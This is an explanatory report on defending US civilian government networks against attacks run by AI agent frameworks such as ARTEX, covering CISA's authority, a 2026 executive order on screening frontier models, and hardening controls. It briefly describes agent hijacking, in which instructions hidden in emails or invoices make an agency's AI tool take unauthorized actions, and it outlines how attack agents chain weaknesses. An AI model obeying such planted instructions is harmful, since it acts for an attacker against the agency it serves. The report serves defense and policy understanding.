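# Hardening Civilian Government Networks Against AI-Driven Cyberattacks, and Screening Frontier Models for Federal Use

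## What are civilian government networks, and who defends them?

Civilian government networks are the computers, software and connections that the non-military departments of the United States government run on. They hold tax returns, medical claims and the records behind pensions and food assistance. An agency may run a cloud service it bought last year beside a program its staff wrote decades ago, and an intruder needs only one weak spot. Attackers can now search for weak spots with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out a chain of steps with little human direction. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the defense of these networks. On November 30, CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state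 and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. In each, intruders had used an agentic offensive framework, which is software that hands stages of a cyberattack to AI agents. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the intruders reached, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

### Which systems are civilian

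Greig also listed federal bodies that had disclosed breaches in the preceding weeks, but did not tie each breach to AI. The list included the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the federal courts. CISA can give orders to only some of these bodies.

The usual definition comes from President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order, which appears among the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. The order counts all agencies as civilian except the Defense Department and the members of the intelligence community. National security systems are also excluded, even inside a civilian department. Congress defined these as systems used for intelligence work, codes and codebreaking tied to national security, command of military forces, weapons, or anything else critical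 to carrying out a military or intelligence mission, as well as systems that hold classified information. Systems for payroll, logistics and similar routine business don't qualify merely because a military mission depends on them.

CISA's authority covers the Treasury's ordinary email but not its classified networks. The FBI falls on both sides of this division because it is part of the Justice Department, but its intelligence branch belongs to the intelligence community. The courts are a separate branch of government.

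| Systems | Who sets the security rules | Can CISA issue binding orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary systems of civilian agencies | Office of Management and Budget, with CISA | Yes |
| National security systems, in any agency | Committee on National Security Systems and the National Security Agency | No |
| Defense Department systems vital to its mission | Secretary of Defense | No |
| Intelligence systems vital to an intelligence mission | Director of National Intelligence | No |
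| Federal courts | The judiciary | No |
| State and local systems | Each state or locality | No |

### Who can order what

Congress settled most of this division of responsibility in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also prepares the President's budget, oversees security policy for federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code, it requires agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the harm a breach would do. It can also hold agencies that fall behind accountable, partly through its control over information technology spending.

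CISA turns that policy into instructions for agencies. The statute gives the powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and CISA's director exercises them on the Secretary's behalf. The main power is to issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory security instructions to agencies. OMB may revise or repeal a directive that departs from its policies. If a substantial threat is known or reasonably suspected, the Secretary may issue an emergency directive ordering an agency head to take any lawful action on a system, but must choose the least intrusive means and the shortest practicable period. Since 2021, CISA has also been authorized to hunt for intruders in civilian agencies' systems without asking or notifying the agencies first.

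These powers are strong on paper, but CISA may run security tools for an agency, or even its whole security program, only if the agency asks. Otherwise the agency's own staff must find and fix the affected machines, and the statute doesn't let CISA penalize an agency that is late. CISA's ability to defend networks also depends on its money and staff, which can shrink while its legal authority stays the same. A week before the President signed the 2026 order on AI security, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described CISA as having shrinking resources and a diminished role, and reported that former officials feared it could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for AI-driven attacks.

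The statute that created the office of National Cyber Director, available on GovInfo, makes the director the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, subject to the President's direction. According to Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, the director has no independent legal authority and can only advise and coordinate, as most presidential aides do. To get an agency to patch a server, the director has to persuade OMB, CISA or the President to require it.

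The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive communications. Its director serves as National Manager for national security systems, and a federal statute requires the National Manager to update the security requirements for those systems at least every two years. The NSA has no comparable power over civilian systems, such as those that hold the Agriculture Department's benefit records. It has nonetheless gained a large role in evaluating AI models because it has long experience attacking and defending computer systems.

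### Why states can be helped but not commanded

State and local governments run many programs that people think of as federal, such as unemployment insurance, Medicaid enrollment, and food assistance. CISA cannot issue binding operational directives to these governments, because Congress defined such directives as compulsory instructions to federal agencies.

Congress could not simply widen the definition to cover state systems, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not order state officers to carry out a federal program. Congress can, however, attach conditions to money or data. A state that receives federal tax records, for example, must already follow the Internal Revenue Service's security rules. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court also let Congress restrict how states disclose drivers' records, because the law regulated states as owners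 of databases. A general federal security standard for state systems might therefore survive a challenge, but Congress has not passed one.

CISA can only help states, by offering advice, scanning services and assistance after a break-in. In the 2026 order, the President also told CISA to make it easier for states to get security tools, and named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as others that should benefit. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists funding for these expanded services among the unresolved issues.

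### One flaw, from discovery to fix

The basic terms of network defense are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose a federal benefits agency has applicants upload their pay slips through a fictional program called ParcelDesk. ParcelDesk saves each upload under the file name the sender supplies, and its programmers forgot to make it check that name. A sender can therefore choose a name that places the file outside the uploads folder, in the folder from which the server runs its own code. This mistake, which nobody has used so far, is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use.

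In March a researcher notices the flaw and writes privately to ParcelDesk's maker. The maker confirms it and obtains a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and does not indicate how serious the flaw is. It lets the maker, the agency and anyone selling a scanning tool know they are discussing the same flaw. In April the maker publishes a patch, a corrected version that checks file names, along with a notice giving the CVE number.

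Attackers also read the notice. One of them compares the old version with the patched one, sees which lines changed and works out why. She then writes a script that uploads a small program under a crafted name and makes the server run it. Within a week, somebody runs the script against a hospital. The script is an exploit, a working way to use a vulnerability to gain access or control. If she had found the flaw before the maker knew of it, security staff would call the flaw a zero-day, because the maker would have had zero days to prepare a fix.

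CISA confirms the attack and adds the CVE number to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used in real intrusions. The benefits agency must now act by the deadline in CISA's patching directive, BOD 26-04. Its staff look for every ParcelDesk server they own and find one missing from the inventory. They try the patch on a test copy, install it, and search their records for suspicious uploads, since patching does not remove an intruder who has already got in. One server is too old to run the new version, so they disconnect it. Patching and disconnecting both count as remediation, which means removing the danger by any effective method.

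A state benefits office that runs ParcelDesk can read the same catalog entry on the same day, but the directive does not require it to act.

All of these terms still apply when attackers use AI agents. CISA observes that agentic offensive frameworks use the same tactics and target the same vulnerabilities as before, but work faster and at a larger scale. In the ParcelDesk case, that would mean less time between the April notice and the first break-in, and many more victims than one hospital.

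### Frontier models and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Guidance for the intelligence agencies, cited in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes it as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. The models that qualify change quickly. In mid-2026, TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, but newer models have since overtaken them.

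The 2026 order uses the narrower term *covered* frontier model for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Skill at unrelated tasks such as legal writing would not qualify a model, but the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities might.

Whether a model is open-weight is a separate question, which depends on how its developer distributes it. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training that determine its output. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through an online service, where the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with adequate hardware can run the model, alter it, and train away its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A civilian agency may prefer an open-weight model because it can keep the model and its data on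 its own machines. The same control may appeal to attackers, and no government can recall the copies they have downloaded.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. In Section 2, he gave CISA 30 days to release binding operational directives and other guidance for civilian systems, with parallel instructions for national security and military systems. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. In Section 3, he gave officials 60 days to build the classified test that the NSA's director uses to determine whether a model is a covered frontier model. They must also design, in the same period, a voluntary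 framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Trusted partners are organizations that get a model early, for example to fix their own software first. In Section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority to require a license, but the disclaimer does not restrain Congress or settle what officials might do under other laws. A developer could not enforce the disclaimer in court, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights.

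Outsiders have had little chance to check how voluntary the scheme is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalized the framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

### Two kinds of screening

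Pre-release review is government testing of a model before its developer gives it to others. Testers examine what the model could do in anyone's hands, especially whether it could help an attacker break into computers. Section 3 of the order covers this kind of review, which is voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service records agreements that predate the order, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, although TechTarget describes the order as the first time the government has asked developers for early access.

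Federal-use screening means the checks that a model or AI service must pass before a civilian agency may buy or run it. The government imposes these checks as a customer, so a developer can avoid them only by not selling to the government. Officials need to know whether a service can be trusted with specific records for a specific task on the machines where it will run. That depends on the model, who hosts it, what data it receives and which other systems it can reach.

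Passing pre-release review is little evidence that a model will win agency approval, and the reverse is also true. A small model with weak hacking skills would fall below the covered threshold and could skip pre-release review, but an agency might still have to reject it because the company hosting it stores data carelessly. A covered frontier model could spend 30 days with government testers and still have no permission to handle tax returns.

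In section 2 of the order, the President told CISA to facilitate agencies' access to covered frontier models "where appropriate", but he did not define when access would be appropriate. An agency that obtains a model this way must still follow the government's rules for buying and running software, which come from other laws and policies.

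## How does AI change attacks on government networks?

AI agents let attackers try familiar methods on more networks, in less time and with less skill. CISA noted in its November 30 alert that the methods themselves have changed little. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had made a similar point four weeks earlier, attributing the danger to weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). An agency that still runs decades-old software probably has many such weaknesses.

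### How an attack framework works

CISA's alert names five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Such software grew out of penetration testing, in which an organization lets someone try to break into its systems and report the weak spots, but it also works against organizations that haven't given permission.

ARTEX has drawn the most attention. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. ARTEX records machines, weaknesses and progress in a shared graph that maps how the findings connect, so later tasks can build on earlier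 discoveries.

The language model selects what to try, and conventional software carries it out. Cisco Talos found frameworks using free scanners, services that map the public internet, collections of leaked passwords and services that bypass CAPTCHAs. Attackers could already run such tools by hand, read the output and decide what to do next. Agents speed up the reading and deciding, which could take a skilled team hours or days.

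People still choose the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary of the FBI's December warning about these tools. But they need less skill than before. Greig quotes an FBI statement that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once.

ARTEX kept spreading after it was removed from GitHub on October 8. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels in web-crawl data from June 1 to November 24, of which 7,596, about 90 percent, first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorized testers rather than attackers, but the count does show that copies remained in use. ARTEX also works with several language models, and the NCSC reports that attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. If a developer closes an attacker's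 account, the attacker may switch to another model.

### Where agents save time

Attackers must first find out which systems an organization has put on the internet. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning dated December 5, describes automated reconnaissance and extensive searches for organizations' web addresses. In the ParcelDesk example, the benefits agency's inventory was missing one server. An AI agent checking every address it can find might discover that server before the agency's staff do.

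An intruder might get in through an unpatched flaw, a guessed or stolen password, or an interface that returns records without checking who is asking. The FBI found scripts for password spraying, or trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. Older tools could do that too, but the FBI says agents differ in that they quickly modify failed requests and use newly discovered credentials. An agent can read an error message and change its next attempt, whereas a simple scanner sends the same probe to every server. In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, Justin Elze argues that persistence and "volume of fire", the number and breadth of attempts a framework can make, can succeed without any novel exploit.

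AI has also given attackers a new way into government networks. An agency's own AI tool may read emails, invoices or customer requests from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions in them that cause the tool to take unauthorized actions. The FBI included this technique, called agent hijacking, in the December warning. Attackers don't need an AI agent of their own to do this.

Intruders usually have to move to other machines after breaking in, because the first one they control rarely holds what they want. The FBI says AI-enabled attacks rapidly chain several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. For example, a test server might expose a settings file containing the password for a program's account, and that account might be able to read the agency's backups. A reviewer might rate each fault as minor, but together they let an attacker on the internet read the backups.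 An AI agent that keeps track of everything it finds is well placed to notice how the faults connect.

Greig reports that Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Cisco Talos warns that frameworks can work too quickly for people to identify, assess and disrupt an attack in time.

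How much agents do after that is less clear, but automation seems more mature at the edge of a network than inside it. Cisco Talos has seen frameworks automate the full attack chain, but it expects the ability to move through a network autonomously, then find and remove data, to come mostly in future versions. The FBI describes attackers using AI to streamline phases "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", but a person could still be making the main choices.

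At the last stage, intruders steal data or do damage. Cisco Talos sees an early sign of automated theft in Volta Infostealer, a data-stealing program whose operators use a model to decide which victims to prioritize. It expects frameworks to eventually launch ransomware on their own. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks in Britain caused downtime, while others gave intruders a foothold that AI agents or people could use later.

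### What officials recorded in autumn 2026

CISA's alert is the most direct evidence about American government networks, because CISA responded to the incidents itself. The alert uses "super intelligence (SI)" for what most people call AI, as does the FBI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces the wording to a Trump administration executive order.

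The alert supports a claim about speed and scale but gives no figures for either. "Numerous" could mean a dozen incidents or several hundred, and CISA did not publish a comparison with the year before. The alert also does not separate attempts from successful break-ins or list what the intruders took.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three staff members at the UK's NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organizations in several sectors reporting incidents (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They said AI hacking frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) notes that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued alerts about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

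The FBI's December 5 warning covers campaigns that have targeted organizations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies, since at least October. The bureau named no victims and announced no arrests.

ARTEX appeared in July, the FBI dates its first malicious use to August at the latest, and the British rise began in September. Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that the more advanced attackers also started moving from simple prompts to agentic workflows that month. The timing suggests that freely available frameworks drove at least part of the increase. But defenders were also learning what to look for. The FBI has published signs of ARTEX activity, such as the word "artex" in the label a program sends when it contacts a website. Defenders might therefore have classed an incident as AI-assisted in November that they would have recorded as an ordinary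 break-in in June.

According to Greig, incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. These figures include breaches that didn't involve AI, and they come from firms that sell breach response services. Still, they make it less likely that the rise in AI-assisted attacks comes entirely from relabeling ordinary attacks.

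Public reporting can also err in the other direction. Technology outages in November affected Microsoft platforms and systems at the Agriculture Department and the National Security Agency, and some people suspected cyberattacks. Officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults, Skinner reports, although the Agriculture Department disclosed a security incident.

### The attack on the European Commission

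On October 22, the European Commission, the European Union's executive branch, detected the first signs of a cyberattack. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused part of the disruption.

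On November 19, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting the Commission's staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. Four days later, the Commission warned users of EU Academy, a website that offers courses to people outside the EU institutions, that intruders had taken names, email addresses and other user data. *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (Cook, 2026) reported that Regnier would not say how many people this affected or whether the Commission had the campaign under control.

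Regnier called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign". It was the first time the EU had reported an attack with an AI tool, according to the Associated Press' *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). Regnier didn't name the tool, but POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, which oversees the digital security of EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX. In a November 4 blog post, CERT-EU itself said only that it was "highly likely" that attackers had used ARTEX against at least one of the bodies it protects.

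None of these statements shows how the work was divided between agents and people. Traces of ARTEX would be equally consistent with agents running the whole break-in and with agents only mapping the Commission's websites before a person took over. The case establishes that attackers using an AI tool disrupted a large government body and took personal data, but not that they needed AI to do so.

### Old flaws and new ones

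Attackers can use AI to find unknown flaws or to exploit ones that have been public for years. Most recorded incidents appear to involve known weaknesses. In the passage Martin quotes, NCSC staff wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". CISA's account of the American incidents is consistent with this.

The main exception so far is a case Amazon reported in November. According to Greig, the company said Chinese hackers had used Cairn while breaching several universities in Asia and had allegedly discovered a zero-day. If that is right, attackers have already used a framework to find a new flaw during a real intrusion. This is a single allegation, however, and many other incidents did not require a zero-day. The record may undercount such cases because investigators recognize known flaws more easily than new ones.

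Many of the old weaknesses have no CVE. The NCSC gives as examples a forgotten key and an unprotected API, which is an interface that lets programs request data or actions from one another. Such mistakes depend on how a particular agency set up its systems, so no vendor will ever publish a patch for them and they will never appear in the KEV catalog. A key may have gone unnoticed for years, but AI agents can now find it in minutes.

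Meanwhile, software makers are finding new flaws at a high rate. In the speech that Martin reported on November 3, Horne said that major providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Linux is an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. At that point, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The marked rise that the NCSC reported three weeks later was in AI-assisted attacks through familiar weaknesses rather than newly found flaws.

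The two trends may well combine. When a maker fixes a flaw that its AI has found, the patch also shows attackers where to look, as the ParcelDesk notice did. The flaw is then an old one, and any agency slow to install the patch is exposed to it. A thousand fixes in a month improve the software, but agency staff have to sort through them all.

In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected the most significant development to be AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits for them. It also judged that AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. So far, there is much more public evidence for the second prediction, the increase in attacks on known vulnerabilities.

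### How quickly exploitation follows disclosure

Analysts usually define time to exploit as the number of days from a flaw's public disclosure to the first known attack that uses it. If ParcelDesk's maker published its notice on April 10 and somebody first used the flaw to attack the hospital on April 16, the time to exploit would be six days. If an attacker had already used the flaw on April 8, the time to exploit would be minus two days, and the flaw would have been a zero-day.

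The average depends heavily on whether analysts use the median or the mean. For three flaws with times of −2, 6 and 90 days, the median is 6 days and the mean is about 31, so one analyst could truthfully report less than a week and another a month. Analysts also use different starting points, with some counting from the patch and others from the publication of the CVE entry.

Other distortions are harder to see. The calculation leaves out flaws with no known attacks. It depends on when defenders notice the first attack, which may be well after it happened. It also makes exploitation in recent years look faster than it was, because a flaw disclosed last month can enter the data only if someone exploited it within the month. A falling average is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect unless the analyst corrects for these distortions.

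CISA's alert includes no time-to-exploit figure. The Canadian figure of under three hours is a different measure. It covers the time from when an attacker picks a target to when they gain privileged access, regardless of how old the exploited flaw is.

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent the year before. Exploitation overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. This is good evidence that unpatched software matters more than it did, but it doesn't show that attackers are exploiting flaws faster. The same rise could come from attacks on flaws that were already several years old.

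Even a perfect time-to-exploit figure measures only the time until the first attack, and most agencies are not the first victim. The benefits agency in the example had some warning because somebody attacked a hospital first. If AI agents let an attacker move from one victim to a thousand in a day, much of that warning disappears, even if the first attack comes no sooner than before. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos makes a related point. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear about it while it can still act.

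### What the most capable models could add

Many of the current attacks use widely available models. The NCSC's reference to cheap open models suggests that attackers can cause serious trouble without the newest frontier model. These attacks are therefore a poor guide to what frontier models can do, and test results from frontier models reveal little about the attacks.

In May, Axios described the US government as bracing for models like Anthropic's Mythos to "supercharge cyberattacks". By December, British officials were using stronger language about AI's offensive capability. In a post for the UK agency NCSC titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argued that the progress of frontier models changes every organization's risk calculation.

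Testers generally measure such capability in two settings. In a capture-the-flag exercise, they give the model a deliberately flawed program and check whether it can retrieve a hidden piece of text. This is easy to score but covers only one step of an intrusion. In a cyber range, they build a simulated network and count how many steps of a longer attack the model completes. A range is closer to a real intrusion, particularly if the test includes security staff who respond to the attack, because without them a model can set off every alarm and still get a full score.

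A high score in either setting shows what a model can do when its testers give it time, tools and a suitable target. Whether attackers can do the same depends on their access to the model and the defenses they meet. Governments still want to test models before release because tests can reveal a danger before it appears in incident reports. If open models match today's frontier models, anyone with the hardware will have access to skills that only a few companies can now offer.

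### Does AI favor attackers?

David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November post, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. According to Martin, Chismon thinks this because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, although they can still do much with it. Mistakes are more serious for defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to the next target, but if a defender's agent wrongly shuts down a benefits system, people stop receiving their payments.

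Attackers also benefit from making more attempts. Suppose each attempt on a network has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Someone working by hand might give up after ten, with a chance of just under 10 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and these numbers are only an illustration, but an attacker who can automate attempts at low cost can do well with mediocre methods.

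In the same calculation, once the agency has closed the weakness, the chance of success per attempt is zero, so making more attempts doesn't help. The NCSC's staff say that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they have seen. If so, it seems unlikely that AI has given attackers a decisive and lasting advantage. Their view better supports the narrower claim that attackers using AI exploit neglected weaknesses much sooner than human attackers did.

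Agents also produce bursts of traffic, so the NCSC considers current frameworks easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may put more emphasis on stealth. CISA advises agencies to watch for high-volume bursts and disabled security tools. Defenders can also use AI to search their own code and networks, and the large number of patches that Horne described suggests that software makers already do so with some success.

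On the present evidence, AI has helped attackers most against organizations with many old weaknesses and few people to fix them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, a well-run federal department may face more of the attacks it already knows how to stop. A rural hospital or water utility is in a worse position. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that such places may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching the alerts overnight, so even an obvious attack could go unnoticed until morning.

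## What does it take to harden an agency's network?

Hardening a network means leaving attackers fewer ways in, limiting what an intruder can reach, and detecting and removing intruders sooner. No agency can make a break-in impossible, because it has to serve the public over the internet and its staff have to read the records that a thief would want. But it can keep one mistake from exposing all of its systems and data.

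The current official list is in CISA's November 30 alert, which urged organizations to take ten actions immediately. Five reduce exposure by taking systems off the internet, patching promptly, adopting stronger logins, trimming permissions and dividing the network. Two concern detection, and three concern preparing for an incident. The alert is advisory, but the patching framework it refers to is a binding directive. Zurier reported that FBI director Kash Patel publicized the bureau's own six-step program, Countershift, a day after the alert.

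### Leaving fewer ways in

To see how these controls work, suppose the fictional benefits agency that ran ParcelDesk also has a gateway, a machine on the internet through which staff and contractors log in from home. Behind the gateway is a database from the 1980s that holds three million payment records and accepts any connection with the right password. A contractor who maintains the database has an account with full control over it. An attacker tells an AI agent to get the payment records.

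The agent starts by listing every address the agency has on the internet. It finds the benefits website, the gateway's login page, the gateway's administration page and a test server that a project team forgot to switch off. The public needs only the website, and staff working from home need only the login page. Reducing internet exposure means taking the rest off the public internet, because the agent can't directly attack a machine it can't contact. The agency's staff compare what an outsider can see with their own inventory, shut down the test server and make the administration page reachable only from inside the network. If a system has to stay online, CISA recommends compensating controls, substitute protections such as accepting connections only from a short list of known addresses.

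The agent next tries to log in. It finds the contractor's password among those leaked from a shopping site, where he used the same one. If the gateway requires only a password, the agent can log in. Many organizations also require a six-digit code from the user's phone, but an attacker can get around that by luring the user to a copy of the login page and passing both the password and the code to the real gateway within seconds.

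Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication prevents this trick. The contractor carries a security key, a small device storing a secret that never leaves it. He doesn't know the secret, so he can't be talked into revealing it. When he logs in, the gateway sends a random challenge, and the key signs it in a way tied to the web address he is visiting. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the attacker gets nothing that the real gateway will accept.

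CISA also tells organizations to eliminate legacy authentication, meaning older login methods that lack such protection. If the agency requires security keys at the gateway but leaves an old email service that accepts passwords alone, the agent can get in through the email service. Security keys don't help if malicious software on the contractor's laptop takes over his session after he logs in, or if a flaw in the gateway lets an attacker skip the login. Such a flaw needs a patch, and CISA says an organization that can't patch promptly should consider removing the machine or adding compensating controls.

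### Limiting what an intruder can reach

If the agent uses such a flaw to take control of the gateway before anyone has published a patch, what the attacker gains depends on what the gateway has permission to do.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account or program has only the permissions its work requires. CISA applies this to public-facing appliances, such as the gateway, and to service principals, which are accounts used by programs. The gateway's account needs only to check logins and pass approved users to the staff application, but an installer in a hurry might let it administer the whole network so that nothing fails during setup. The contractor doesn't need permanent control of the database either. The agency can grant it for four hours when he has maintenance to do, then withdraw it. Outside those hours, someone who had stolen his account couldn't use it to control the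 database.

An agency has to know who has access to its systems before it can judge whether they have too much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran into this problem when it examined the access of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that auditors could not establish the full extent of DOGE's system access at six agencies or whether the agencies had followed security rules. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. The auditors therefore couldn't confirm that DOGE's access was limited, though this doesn't prove it was excessive.

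Segmentation divides a network with physical or logical boundaries. Firewalls at each boundary block all traffic except what their rules allow. If the benefits agency has 200 machines on an undivided network, an intruder who controls one can try to attack the other 199. If the agency divides them into ten groups of 20 and blocks all traffic between groups, the intruder can reach only the other 19 in the same group. In practice, the agency can't block all of that traffic, because caseworkers use an application in one group that reads the database in another. An intruder will look for these permitted routes, so the agency should allow as few as possible and monitor them closely.

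Segmentation may be the main protection available for the old database. The database can't use security keys or run current security software, but the agency can put a modern server in front of it and block every other connection. That server checks each user's identity and lets each account read at most 500 records a day, which is plenty for a caseworker who handles 60. At that limit, even a fast AI agent would need 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to copy three million records through one stolen account, and 60 days with a hundred accounts.

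### Detecting and removing an intruder

Intruders often try to delete the records of what they did, so CISA recommends sending logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. At the benefits agency, each machine copies its logs to that platform as events happen, using an account that can add entries but not change or erase them. If the agent wipes the gateway's own logs, the copies survive, and defenders can treat the sudden stop in new entries from the gateway as a warning.

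The agency's staff also need to know what normal activity looks like. CISA suggests examining outgoing traffic for departures from a system's usual behavior, because an attack framework may contact outside services while it exploits a flaw or removes data. This works particularly well for the old database, which has no reason to contact the internet, so even one outgoing connection calls for an immediate response. It is harder with a busy web server, which contacts hundreds of outside addresses on an ordinary day, so one more is easy to miss.

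Large departments still have gaps in their cloud security. In June, GAO made 12 recommendations on cloud security and called on the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

Somebody has to act on an alarm. In the Canadian incidents that Greig reported, attackers needed less than three hours to gain privileged access. If the agent breaks into the gateway at 1 a.m. and works at a similar pace, it could reach the database by 4 a.m. An analyst who arrives at 8 a.m. would be too late. An employee on night duty may also be too late if she has to find a director to authorize disconnecting the gateway.

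CISA tells organizations to settle who has authority before an incident by identifying system owners and designating people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" when one occurs. The night employee can then disconnect the gateway at 1:20 and tell the director afterward. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also describes this advance authorization as central to the guidance.

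Automatic containment goes further, since software disables an account or isolates a machine without waiting for anyone. CISA doesn't ask for this in its alert, and mistakes can do serious harm, so the agency should be selective. It could reasonably let software lock the contractor's account but leave disconnecting the payment database to the employee on duty. It should test both, because an untested rule might also cut off the people trying to fix the problem.

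The last job is recovery. Before rebuilding anything, staff must save disk images and the contents of memory, since restarting a machine destroys some of the evidence. They must also close the original hole and replace stolen passwords, or the agent may be back within minutes. Then they can rebuild the affected machines, restore data from backups that ordinary network accounts can't alter, and reconnect. CISA tells organizations to practice collecting this evidence and to rehearse plans for several kinds of incident, including stolen identities and misuse of APIs. Its list has no separate item on restoring from backups, even though the FBI and others expect attackers to do damage as well as steal.

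Rehearsals tend to reveal problems. The benefits agency might learn that restoring the database takes six days rather than one. It might also learn that only one person, a contractor, knows how to restore it, and that the agency has just disabled that contractor's account.

### Which controls matter more at machine speed

CISA does not rank its ten actions, but some should lose less value than others when attackers automate, mostly because of timing. An agency can stop an intruder if it detects and contains the attack before the intruder reaches the data. An agency that takes eight hours to do this can stop an attacker who needs three days, but not one who needs three hours.

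Removing a server from the internet, requiring security keys and blocking traffic between segments all work without anyone having to react. Limits like the 500-record cap also slow the intruder down, which gives staff time to notice. A log that somebody reads once a week will help investigators work out what happened but won't stop the theft.

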